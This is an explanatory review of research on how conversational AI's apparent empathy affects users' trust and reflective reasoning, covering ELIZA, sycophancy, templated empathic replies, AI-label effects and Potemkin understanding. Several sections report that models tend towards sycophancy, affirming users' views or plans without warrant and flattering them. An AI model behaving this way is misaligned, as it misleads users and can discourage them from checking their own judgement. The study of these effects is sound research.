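# How the apparent empathy and understanding of conversational AI affect users' reflective reasoning

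## What counts as apparent empathy and as reflective reasoning

People use chatbots for facts and errands, and increasingly for personal troubles. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* cites surveys showing that nearly a quarter of American adults have turned to AI for emotional support or mental health advice. The replies often read as though someone had understood and cared. Psychologists and computer scientists study how that impression affects users' reasoning, particularly whether people who feel understood check, doubt and revise their views less.

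The impression is much older than current technology. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, usually considered the world's first chatbot, in the early 1960s. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) report finding an original printout of the code among his papers and getting it running again, so anyone can now check how simple the program was.

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that scans a typed sentence for keywords, picks the one with the highest rank and applies a rule that belongs to it. The rule cuts the sentence into pieces and puts some of them into a stock phrase. For example, if a user types "I am lonely at work," a rule for "I am" can produce "How long have you been lonely at work?" The user answers, "Since my sister moved away." The word "sister" is on a list of family words, which triggers "Tell me more about your family." The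 user adds that nobody there ever calls, and the program replies, "Really, nobody?" These replies seem to come from a listener who followed the change of subject from work to family and noticed the hurt in the last remark. But the first rule would put whatever followed "I am" into the same question, even if the result made no sense.

Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers. He chose this setting because such a therapist mostly repeats the patient's own words and can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the request has some purpose. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the speaker, and that it maintains the speaker's "sense of being heard and understood". He also saw a danger that people may come to trust the program's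 judgement, since an illusion of understanding is so easy to create.

A decade later, Weizenbaum made the stronger claim that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He based this on his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months and knew what it was. According to his accounts, collected in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), she typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. This is weak evidence of delusion, since people can want privacy when typing about themselves without being deluded. The project's researchers could not establish who she was. They also found hand-edited versions of his sample dialogue, so the published exchange is not a raw transcript. Systematic evidence would have required experiments. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum meant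 the program as a platform for such research into how people interpret machines, though he never used it that way.

The "ELIZA effect" is the tendency to read more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its workings justify. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a form of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human, and compares it to seeing faces in clouds. Until recently, fluent, responsive language came only from people, so readers infer a person behind it, and may do so even when they know that a program produced it.

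Today's chatbots give users far more to base that inference on. They run on large language models, which developers train in two broad stages. In the first, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of human writing. That writing includes a great deal of comfort and advice, so the model can write as supportive people do. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers and mark the ones they prefer, and further training makes answers of that kind more likely.

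### Warmth, agreement and ready-made answers

Apparent empathy means wording that a user takes as a sign of being understood and cared about, whether or not the AI understands or cares. The psychologist Mark Davis told the Association for Psychological Science that, with empathy, "everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees". He and his co-authors warn of the "jingle fallacy", the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name.

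Empathy is commonly divided into three components. Cognitive empathy is understanding what someone feels, affective (or emotional) empathy is sharing the feeling, and motivational empathy is wanting to help. A person can have one without the others. A swindler, for example, may understand exactly what a victim feels without wanting to help. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) measured each component with one statement about a piece of relationship advice. Raters judged whether the writer seemed to detect the other person's emotional state, to experience similar emotions or situations, and to be motivated to engage empathetically. All three items record the impression the text makes on a reader. The affective item also combines shared feeling with similar experience, although a writer may have been through a similar break-up without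 feeling anything now.

Warmth is a friendly, caring manner of speaking. It can vary separately from agreement, though the two are easy to confuse because friendly people often agree. Suppose a user writes, "My sister forgot my birthday, so I'm not going to her wedding. That's fair, isn't it?"

| | Agrees | Disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "I'm so sorry, that must have hurt. And yes, it's fair. She showed you where you stand." | "I'm so sorry, that must have hurt. I don't think it's fair, though. A forgotten date is small beside a wedding." |
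| Neutral | "Yes. She missed your occasion, so you may miss hers." | "No. Forgetting may be an oversight, and staying away is deliberate." |

Both warm replies acknowledge the hurt, but only one endorses the plan. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, used a similar grid. They had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot that either complimented them or kept a neutral tone, and that either moved towards their opinion or kept a balanced one. Moving towards the user's opinion raised trust when the tone was neutral but lowered it when the chatbot also gave compliments. Their grid differs slightly from the one above, since compliments are narrower than warmth and balance is milder than disagreement.

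Agreement is not a fault in itself. If the sister had a long record of cruelty, "yes, it's fair" might be sound advice. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when this is not warranted. Social sycophancy affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image rather than a factual claim, and it is hard to judge whether the affirmation is warranted because there is no correct answer to check it against. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that the same reply can be proper support in one context and sycophancy in another, so better detection software cannot tell them apart until somebody specifies the boundary.

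*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by measuring how a chatbot's behaviour strikes people who read the conversation. Its eight items fall into three groups: uncritical agreement (it supported the user's viewpoint and did not question assumptions), obsequiousness (excessive flattery, eagerness to please) and excitement. The groups correlate only weakly to moderately, which supports treating them as distinct. But sycophancy ratings were positively associated with empathy ratings, so readers tend to perceive together the qualities that the table separates. The agreement items also don't measure whether the user was right, so a chatbot scores as high on them for backing a foolish user as for backing a sensible one.

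All four replies in the table also give a verdict. A chatbot could instead ask what the user hopes the sister will learn from an empty chair, and leave the judgement to the user. Giving a ready-made answer is therefore a third feature of a reply, separate from tone and agreement. Three terms describe how people rely on such answers. Cognitive offloading is handing part of a task to a tool while still judging the result, as with a calculator. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Surrender does not depend on whether the answer is right, so someone who copies a correct answer without checking it has surrendered but has not, in that case, over-relied.

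### Fast answers and second thoughts

Reflective reasoning is questioning one's first answer or view, weighing alternatives, and revising it when there is good reason to. The usual framework for it is dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defines the two more exactly. Type 1 processes run automatically and don't need working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Type 2 processes do need working memory, and they allow hypothetical thinking, which is considering a possibility while keeping it separate from what one believes. On this account, Type 1 processes supply a default answer, and Type 2 processes may or may not intervene.

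Reflective thinking is usually slower than intuitive thinking, but speed does not define the difference. An experienced nurse can make a quick judgement that is right, and a person can spend an hour of careful thought defending a mistake. Critics have argued that dual-process theories use vague definitions, that the features they list do not reliably occur together, and that a single process could explain the same data. Evans and Stanovich accept much of the first two criticisms for many versions of the theory but reject the third. Research on chatbots needs only the theory's modest claim that people form a first answer and sometimes reconsider it.

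Whether people go back for a second look depends on more than intelligence. *Distinguishing the reflective, algorithmic, and autonomous minds* (Stanovich, 2009) divides deliberate thinking into two parts. The algorithmic mind is the capacity to carry a line of reasoning through, roughly what IQ tests measure. The reflective mind is the set of dispositions that govern whether a person uses that capacity. A review of Stanovich's later book, *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*, lists among these dispositions the tendency to collect information before making up one's mind, to look for different viewpoints and to avoid absolutes. A conversation with an agreeable chatbot is unlikely to change anyone's capacity to reason. If it does harm, it more likely does so by removing the occasion for a second look.

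Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, devised a three-question test of that second look, the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one question a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Ten cents comes to mind at once. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, then

*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2*x* = 0.10 and *x* = 0.05.

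The ball costs five cents. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to notice that the first answer that comes to mind needs checking. Of 3,428 respondents, most of them American undergraduates, 33% got none of the three questions right and 17% got all three. Some had crossed out "10 cents" in the margin next to "5 cents", and Frederick never saw the reverse. Those who answered ten cents guessed that 92% of people would solve the problem, while those who answered five guessed 62%, so people who got it wrong mostly did not realize that it was misleading.

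### What studies measure in place of reflection

Researchers cannot observe reflection directly, so they rely on indirect measures, most commonly accuracy on a test like Frederick's. *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* defends the test on the ground that it measures what people do rather than what they report about themselves. But the questions also require some numerical skill, and people who have seen the bat-and-ball problem before can answer from memory. People with access to a chatbot may also copy a right answer from it. Shaw and Nave therefore made their chatbot give wrong answers to some questions and had another group work without it.

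Comparing people's confidence with their accuracy comes closer to measuring self-doubt. Someone who claims to be 80% sure of each of ten answers is well calibrated if eight are right and overconfident if only four are. The measure needs questions with known answers, so it is of little use for personal matters, such as those involving a wedding or a sister. It also fails to identify people who report low confidence out of habit without checking anything.

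When a dispute has no correct answer to score against, researchers often measure whether participants will revise their position, using how far they move on a scale after an objection or whether they would apologise. A change of position alone does not show that the reasons justified it. A user may give way to every objection with very little reflection, or think hard and rightly keep the same position.

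Perspective-taking is the tendency to adopt or reconstruct another person's standpoint. Like cognitive empathy, it involves understanding another mind, but here the user does the understanding. It is part of reasoning well about a quarrel, though a person can picture the other side vividly and still give it no weight. Researchers usually measure intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one's own view may be wrong, with a questionnaire. But people who don't check their thinking are badly placed to report that, as Frederick's ten-cent respondents illustrate. Persistence, or how long someone keeps working at a hard problem without help, reflects willingness to make an effort but not what the effort goes into, and giving up on a hopeless approach can be the more reflective choice.

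Because these measures use different scales, studies often express their results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / pooled standard deviation.

In a study by Festor and colleagues, raters scored relationship advice for cognitive empathy on a five-point scale. Advice from a language model averaged 4.08, and advice from people averaged 3.56. The standard deviations were 0.88 and 1.17, which pool to about 1.04. Dividing the 0.52 difference in means by 1.04 gives a *d* of 0.50, which is medium by convention (0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). If the scores are bell-shaped, a *d* of 0.5 means that a randomly chosen score from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 64% of the time. It doesn't show whether half a point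 on such a scale matters to anyone.

The same agreeable chatbot can also yield quite different values of *d* depending on the comparison condition. In a hypothetical experiment, people talk over a quarrel and then rate their certainty of being in the right. Their average rating out of 100 is 66 with an agreeable AI, 64 with a neutral one, 60 with no AI and 54 with a disapproving one, and the standard deviation is 12 in every condition. The effect of the agreeable AI is then 1.0 against the disapproving AI, 0.5 against no AI and about 0.17 against the neutral one. Half of the largest effect arises because the disapproving AI lowers certainty relative to no AI.

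A neutral AI is also hard to build. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes language models as tending towards sycophancy even without instructions to please, so the study passed each neutral reply through the model a second time to remove leftover validation. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares deliberately more sycophantic chatbots with models under a baseline prompt. This comparison measures the effect of extra agreement, beyond any the baseline model already shows.

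## How chatbots make people feel understood

When people tell a chatbot about their troubles, its replies tend to follow one template. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) identified this template in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* by studying replies to 101 Reddit posts about problems with partners, family, work, travel or mental health. Three language models wrote 303 replies, and 27 people with degrees in psychology or related fields wrote another 290. The researchers asked the people to reply as a close friend would, as empathically as they could, and told the models to write an empathic reply as a "peer supporter" in at most 150 words.

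Annotators then labeled the phrases in these replies with ten "tactics", or ways a writer shows empathy. Seven of the tactics make up the template. The table below shows these seven in a typical order, in an invented reply to the user who plans to skip a sister's wedding over a forgotten birthday.

| Invented reply | Tactic |
|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry." | Emotional expression (X): the writer's own reaction |
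| "Your sister forgot your birthday, and now you don't want to go to her wedding." | Paraphrasing (P): restating what the person wrote |
| "Anyone would be hurt by that." | Validation (V): reassuring the person that the feeling is normal |
| "You're strong enough to get through this." | Empowerment (E): praising the person's character or abilities |
| "You could write to her before you decide." | Advice (A) |
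| "Anger often fades after a few days." | Information (I) |
| "She may have been overwhelmed by the planning." | Reappraisal (R): offering another way to see the situation |
| "Meanwhile, talk to a friend you trust." | Advice (A) |

In the researchers' shorthand this reply is XPVEAIRA, which fits the pattern

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+

Square brackets mean any of the letters inside them, a plus sign means one or more of these in any order, and a question mark means the element is optional. So the models usually begin by restating the problem and reassuring the person, then alternate between practical suggestions and encouragement. Longer replies repeat the last two groups.

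The longest version of the pattern, counting replies that complete a shorter one, fit 83 to 90% of the model replies and 40% of the human ones. Because the researchers had found the pattern in these same replies, they tested it again on 1,000 posts with newer models. It fit 60 to 83% of the new model replies but only 6% of the human ones. The 6% figure exaggerates the contrast because it comes from popular Reddit comments. Nobody had asked the commenters to be empathic, and 68% of the comments mentioned the writer's own life. The 40% figure is a fairer comparison, although the researchers could not rule out that some of those writers had used AI.

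A separate group of 500 people rated the replies from the first sample for empathy on a five-point scale, without knowing who had written them. The human replies averaged 3.71, and the three models' replies averaged 4.14, 4.18 and 4.20, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Length doesn't explain the difference, since the human replies were on average at least as long as any model's. But the ratings compare writers rather than tactics, so they don't show that the template itself produces the higher scores.

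*Empathy on Demand* (Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand, 2026) proposes that three signals make people feel heard: showing a grasp of their situation, validating their emotion, and pointing to something they can do. In the experiment, 431 people read an abusive online message and rated supportive replies to it. They rated GPT-4o's replies higher than those of both laypeople and mental health professionals on all three signals. GPT-4o's lead over the professionals was largest for pointing to action, with an average rating of 5.22 compared with 3.61. For validation, its lead over the professionals was *d* = 0.80. When GPT-4o itself rated a larger set of replies, that lead was *d* = 4.67, so automated ratings of empathy can greatly overstate a difference that people notice.

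A reply can be warm without agreeing with the user. The invented reply above, for example, never says whether skipping the wedding is fair. Validation is the tactic most likely to become agreement. Gueorguieva and colleagues' example of it, "You're not overreacting", is already a judgment of the user's reaction. The template also regularly includes ready-made answers. In the first sample, 89 to 99% of model replies gave advice, and Bergner and colleagues counted an average of 5.6 coping strategies per model reply, compared with 1.3 per human reply. Only 1 to 11% of model replies in the first sample asked questions, which would leave some of the thinking to the user. However, models may ask more questions in conversation, since a single answer to a forum post leaves little room for them.

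### The same words from a different source

*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review by Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), found that people rate AI-written language as more empathic than human-written language, but rate a text as less empathic when they think AI wrote it. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, all 19 of the review's effect sizes comparing the two kinds of writing favoured AI, by about half a standard deviation on average.

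The psychologist Anat Perry became interested in this contradiction through Koko, an online service where strangers support one another. Koko let users write messages with the help of a language model, and its chief executive said that recipients rated those messages higher than ones written by people alone. The experiment caused controversy, and the company withdrew the feature. Perry concluded that "we don't truly understand what we actually value in human empathy", according to The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026).

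Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested whether the supposed source of a reply affects how people respond to it. In nine studies, 6,282 participants described an emotional experience of their own and received a reply written by a model, but the researchers told some of them that it came from a person. Those participants found the reply more empathic and supportive than the others did, and it left them with more positive and fewer negative feelings. The result held for different models, reply lengths and delays. Among people who thought they had a human reply, those who believed that AI had helped to write it rated it as less empathic.

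How much an AI label lowered a reply's value depended on what the reply expressed. In one study, researchers had the model emphasize one component of empathy at a time. Cognitive replies named the person's feelings ("it seems like you're very angry or sad"), affective replies claimed to share them, and motivational replies offered support ("I'm here for you"). According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, participants valued the cognitive replies almost equally under either label. The affective and motivational replies lost value when they appeared to come from AI. Many participants also chose to wait for a human response rather than get an AI one immediately, and some waited just to have a person read their story without replying.

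Festor and colleagues found a weaker penalty for the AI label. Their raters read advice to a friend facing a break-up, half of it written by people and half by GPT-4, with labels that were sometimes false. In the first experiment (n = 641), the label had no significant effect on perceived quality or on any component of empathy. Whatever the label, the model's advice scored higher than the human advice for quality, cognitive empathy and motivational empathy. The averages still differed in the usual direction, with advice scoring 0.04 to 0.22 points out of five lower under an AI label than under a human label in all eight comparisons. Nearly a third of the original participants were excluded because they failed to recall their instructions, which suggests that the label was easy to overlook.

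A second experiment (n = 500) therefore repeated the label on every page and added an icon. This time people rated advice lower when it was labeled as AI-written, both for overall quality (3.60 vs. 3.91) and for emotional empathy (3.08 vs. 3.41). The differences for cognitive and motivational empathy were in the same direction but did not meet the study's strict threshold for significance. For overall quality, the actual writer had about twice as large an effect as the label (*d* = 0.53 vs. 0.26).

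Two features of this design may have kept the penalty small. The raters were judging advice meant for somebody else, while Rubin and colleagues gave people replies to their own experiences. Festor and colleagues had also chosen the texts that earlier readers considered most human, so even the model's advice showed little sign of its origin. The penalty looks real, but it does not always cancel the advantage of the wording. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment in which people given correctly labelled replies felt equally heard by AI and by humans.

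Ratings also don't determine where people go for comfort. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* points out that most experiments assign participants a source of empathy, whereas people outside the laboratory choose one. When participants could choose, they chose human empathy, even though they rated AI empathy higher.

### Empathy as a sign of commitment

*Empathy as a predictive signal* (Perry, 2026) attributes the penalty to what people infer from empathy about the future of a relationship. When another person shows genuine empathy, the recipient changes their expectations about how close the relationship is and whether that person will be there later. Listening takes time and emotional energy, which are both limited. If a colleague unexpectedly spends an hour listening to someone talk about their divorce, that person is comforted and also learns that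 the colleague is willing to give them that time.

Suppose a colleague who is becoming a friend would listen for an hour with probability 0.6, and one who is merely polite would do so with probability 0.1. An hour of listening then multiplies the odds of friendship by 0.6/0.1 = 6, so odds of 1 to 3 become 2 to 1. A chatbot gives everyone the same patient attention whether or not a friendship is forming, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

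This account explains why people value human messages less when they think AI has edited them, since editing makes the sender's effort harder to judge. It also fits the difference between replies like "I'm here for you", which is close to a promise and so depends on who makes it, and "it seems like you're very angry", which can be accurate whoever writes it. In her 2026 conference talk *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, Perry reported experiments that varied both the storyteller's and the responder's effort. The more human effort participants perceived, the more empathy, trust and support they reported.

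The penalty probably has causes other than commitment. APS Observer's *Teaching* column mentions two from the review by Ong and colleagues: a general mistrust of machines, and the sense that caring words are deceptive when they come from something that cannot care. Evidence from medicine suggests that general mistrust plays a part. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice as less empathic (*d* = 0.27), and less reliable by almost the same amount, when they believed that AI had written it. Perry's account alone would not predict the lower reliability ratings, because a reader doesn't need a future relationship with the writer to value reliable advice.

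### Which signals raise trust

Apparent empathy could affect users' reasoning by making them readier to believe what a chatbot tells them. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 115 participants, mostly students, who all knew they were talking to an AI. Each discussed one topic, such as biology or relationship advice, in 18 short exchanges. For one group, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in every combination. For the other group, they varied cognitive and affective empathy in the same way. The table shows how much average ratings, on seven-point scales, changed when a trait went from minimal to maximal.

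| Trait in the chatbot's instructions | Human-likeness | Trust | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 | +0.53 |
| Competence | no significant effect | +2.31 | +3.02 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 | +0.87 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | no significant effect | no significant effect |

Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human, and more similar and closer to the user. It did not significantly affect trust, usefulness or frustration, which the researchers call epistemic outcomes. Cognitive empathy affected all of these. Most of the gains came between the minimal and medium levels of empathy. Personal topics made the chatbot seem more human than factual ones did, but did not raise trust.

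However, the instructions did not fully separate the two kinds of empathy. The instructions for affective empathy raised participants' ratings of the chatbot's *cognitive* empathy by 0.46 points, more than the instructions for cognitive empathy did (0.31). The instructions for cognitive empathy also raised perceived competence by 0.80, and competence had by far the largest effect on trust. Replies that showed understanding may therefore have increased trust by making the chatbot seem more competent. The empathy group had only 57 people, so the study could also have missed a small effect of affective empathy.

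Rubin and colleagues found that an AI label hardly changes how much people value replies that show cognitive empathy, the kind that raised trust in this experiment. If both findings hold, knowing that they are talking to a machine may make users less comforted by "I feel your pain" without much reducing their trust in a chatbot that accurately summarizes their problem. This inference combines two quite different study designs, but it is a reason to doubt that an AI label alone will make users more careful.

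Empathic wording can also affect how people see advice that is not itself empathic. Many chatbots now display a "thinking" text before they answer. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, had 234 people describe a bad habit and a recent upsetting situation to a chatbot. One group first saw five seconds of "thinking" about giving safe, validating support, another saw "thinking" about reliable expertise, and a third saw none. The chatbot then gave a short, practical suggestion, generated from the same prompt for all three groups. The displayed text came from a separate prompt that asked the model to state its values and intentions, and it played no part in producing the suggestion.

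The supportive text raised perceived empathy from 45.8 with no text to 55.6 on a 100-point scale, and made the chatbot seem warmer. Only the expertise text significantly raised the combined score for understanding and trust, from 61.7 to 71.6, although it did not make the chatbot seem significantly more competent. Both texts came with the same pause, which some participants took as a sign of careful thought, so the pause may explain part of the difference from the group with no text. But the supportive text also scored higher than the expertise text on emotional responsiveness.

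Some participants said the tone affected their willingness to take advice. One was "willing to accept the suggestion based on the empathy expressed". Others found the empathy patronizing or fake, and some were disappointed when an ordinary suggestion followed a caring introduction. These comments show that some users treat warmth as a reason to accept a suggestion, though the experiment did not record whether anyone followed the advice.

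### Is simulated empathy worth having?

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) argue in *In praise of empathic AI* that AI's expressions of empathy can benefit the people who receive them. They leave aside whether a model can be empathic at all. Human empathy is scarce because people tire of giving it, often avoid giving it to strangers and favour members of their own group. In the researchers' own trials, ChatGPT had none of these limits. People also disclose more to virtual agents because they worry less about being judged. They may benefit even when they know that the empathy is simulated, much as viewers become attached to a television character. This last point is consistent with the finding that people felt equally heard by AI and human replies when both were correctly labelled.

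*Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (Thornton, 2026) disputes both the claim that AI is better at empathy and the conclusion that people should therefore use it. Thornton attributes AI's high empathy ratings to the wisdom of the crowd. When hundreds of visitors to a livestock fair guessed an animal's weight in 1906, the average was closer than most individual guesses because the errors cancelled out. Thornton argues that a language model similarly combines the comforting words of countless people, filtering out the clumsy remarks that any one person might make. On this view, experiments that compare a model with individual writers are comparing a crowd with its members.

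The template study gives some support to the idea that models have learned the typical supportive reply. Ranked by how often they were used, the tactics came in nearly the same order for models and psychology-trained writers, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, but the models kept more consistently to the common ones. Learning the typical reply is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because developers also train models towards answers that raters prefer, which may not be the typical ones.

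The analogy is limited for advice because everyone at the fair could see the animal, and it had one true weight. The right response to a quarrel over a wedding depends on facts about the sister that the user may have left out. Thornton similarly warns that AI support tends to reinforce what people already think, since the model "only has the information you feed it".

Thornton's second analogy is with placebos. A sugar pill can make a patient feel better, but that doesn't settle whether a doctor should prescribe it. He argues that even clear benefits may likewise not justify the use of empathic AI. Inzlicht and colleagues accept part of this worry, since they consider it dishonest to offer AI empathy without disclosing its source. They also concede that unconditional empathy could distort moral judgement, for example by validating someone's wish to exploit the people close to them. They leave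 open whether AI can combine empathy with moral discernment. The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest, and they differ mainly on how much weight to give to the relief people feel.

In these experiments, researchers asked participants little more than how empathic a reply was, how they felt, how much they trusted the chatbot and whom they would rather talk to, usually within minutes of a first exchange. They did not test whether participants went on to check the advice, consider the other person's side or change their minds. Someone who feels understood by the reply about the wedding and rates it highly for empathy might become calm enough to ring the sister and ask what happened, or might feel that the matter is settled and stop thinking about it.

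## Telling simulated from genuine understanding

Suppose a chatbot tells the user with the wedding dilemma, "It sounds as though the birthday was only the last straw." The user feels understood, but a sceptical friend insists that the chatbot did not understand anything. The friend could mean that the chatbot would go wrong if the details of the story changed, or that it found the right words by the wrong kind of process, such as fitting keywords into stock phrases as ELIZA did. The friend could also mean that the chatbot has no conscious experience, and so cannot know what it is like when a sister forgets one's birthday. Each doubt calls for different evidence. Behavioural tests can show how well a chatbot handles changed details, and research on the inside of a model can reveal part of the process, but there is no accepted test for conscious experience.

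### Why good answers may not be enough

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a closed room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes and passes out the characters the rules prescribe. The rules are so good that readers outside think a native speaker wrote the answers, yet Searle understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer running a program also manipulates symbols by their form alone, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself amount to understanding, however good the output. He accepted that a machine could understand, since he counted the brain as a machine, but argued that a program alone does not reproduce whatever in the brain produces understanding.

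Most replies come from functionalists, who define a belief or feeling by what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it leads to. According to the "systems reply", Searle is only one part of the room, and the whole room might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands Chinese though no single neuron does. Searle answered that he could memorize the rule book and work outside the room. He would then be the whole system and still not understand a word. Functionalists respond that he would be running a second system in his head, and that we can't infer from his own ignorance of Chinese whether that system understands it. The "robot reply" would connect the program to cameras and limbs, so that its symbol for "hamburger" is linked to actual hamburgers. Searle objects that a camera only supplies more symbols. The two sides still disagree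 about whether Searle's sense of not understanding is evidence about anything beyond Searle himself.

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against a different view, that intelligence is just the capacity to behave sensibly. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible hour-long conversation. When the user types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would pass any hour-long test, although it only looks up its replies. Block concluded that intelligence must depend on how a system produces its answers. Functionalists can accept this, because the machine has the wrong internal organization by their standards too.

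Such a machine could not exist in practice. If a user could choose among only 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 20 turns, the table would need

1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ conversations,

and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Block needed the machine only to be conceivable. But its impossibility means that a real system that handles many unfamiliar conversations well must be exploiting some regularity in language or in the world. Behaviour is therefore evidence about organization after all, provided that the tests include cases the system cannot have memorized.

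### Potemkin understanding

A teacher can usually check whether a pupil understands haikus by asking for a definition instead of asking about every poem, since people who can explain that the lines have five, seven and five syllables can generally recognize a haiku too. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) sets out formally when this inference is safe.

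Let *X* be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that gives each string the value 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid), and one interpretation, *f*₀, is correct. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so human interpretations form a small set *H*. Someone who believes that the middle line has eight syllables will give a wrong definition and also write wrong haikus, all wrong in the same way. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions *S* that exposes every human misunderstanding:

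if *f* is in *H*, and *f*(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*₀.

This guarantee covers only interpretations in *H*. A language model might define a haiku correctly and then accept poems with eight syllables in the middle line, a combination that no person would produce. Such a model would pass the keystone even though *f* ≠ *f*₀. The researchers call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

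To measure it, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models were then asked to apply the concepts by classifying examples, producing new ones under given constraints, and editing examples so that they did or did not fit. The Potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong when it has defined the concept correctly. For classification, where guessing would be right half the time, the researchers doubled the share so that 1 means no better than chance. The overall rate was 0.55 for classification, meaning that models misclassified about 27.5% of examples, and 0.40 for both producing and editing.

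In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it then had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". The researchers asked whether the two words rhyme, and it correctly answered that they do not.

People also recite definitions they cannot apply, so a correct definition alone is a lenient test of understanding. When the researchers also required several correct classifications, performance on further questions improved only modestly. They argued from examples, without a human comparison group, that people who understood the concepts would not make the same mistakes. That argument is convincing for rhymes but less so for psychological biases, where the test items were posts from a Reddit forum on which people ask whether they are overreacting. Experts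 can disagree about these posts, which are also the test items closest to what users ask chatbots about their own lives.

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and no re-run on newer ones seems to exist, so the rates are not measurements of current chatbots. A second test in the same study suggests that one part of the problem, inconsistency, was already shrinking. Models produced an example of a concept and then judged, in a separate query, whether the example fit the concept. On a scale where 0 is full consistency and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before answering, scored 0.04. Yet R1's Potemkin rates were still between 0.39 and 0.52, which shows that a model can judge its own examples consistently and still misapply concepts.

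### Whether models can track other people's beliefs

Theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and feelings to others, overlaps with cognitive empathy. Psychologists often test it with stories about false beliefs. In one, a bag labeled "chocolate" holds popcorn, and the test-taker has to say what someone who reads the label but can't see inside expects to find. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave GPT-4 forty newly written tasks of this kind, and it solved about as many as six-year-olds do. The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman changed such stories so that nobody was deceived, for example by making the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 passed the originals and failed many of the altered versions.

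Newer models do much better. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found near-perfect scores on the classic stories for GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek-R1. They also wrote new stories on Ullman's principles, which the models could not have seen in training. Claude got full marks on 10 of 14 questions when it reasoned before answering, but on only 4 when it did not. Every model failed one pair of questions. In one of these, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. In its written reasoning, Claude identified a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. But the flower is on top of the suitcase, not inside it, so Adu would see it on coming in. The researchers think the models failed because they have difficulty picturing the scene, and they attribute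 the general improvement to more reliable reasoning rather than a new kind of social ability.

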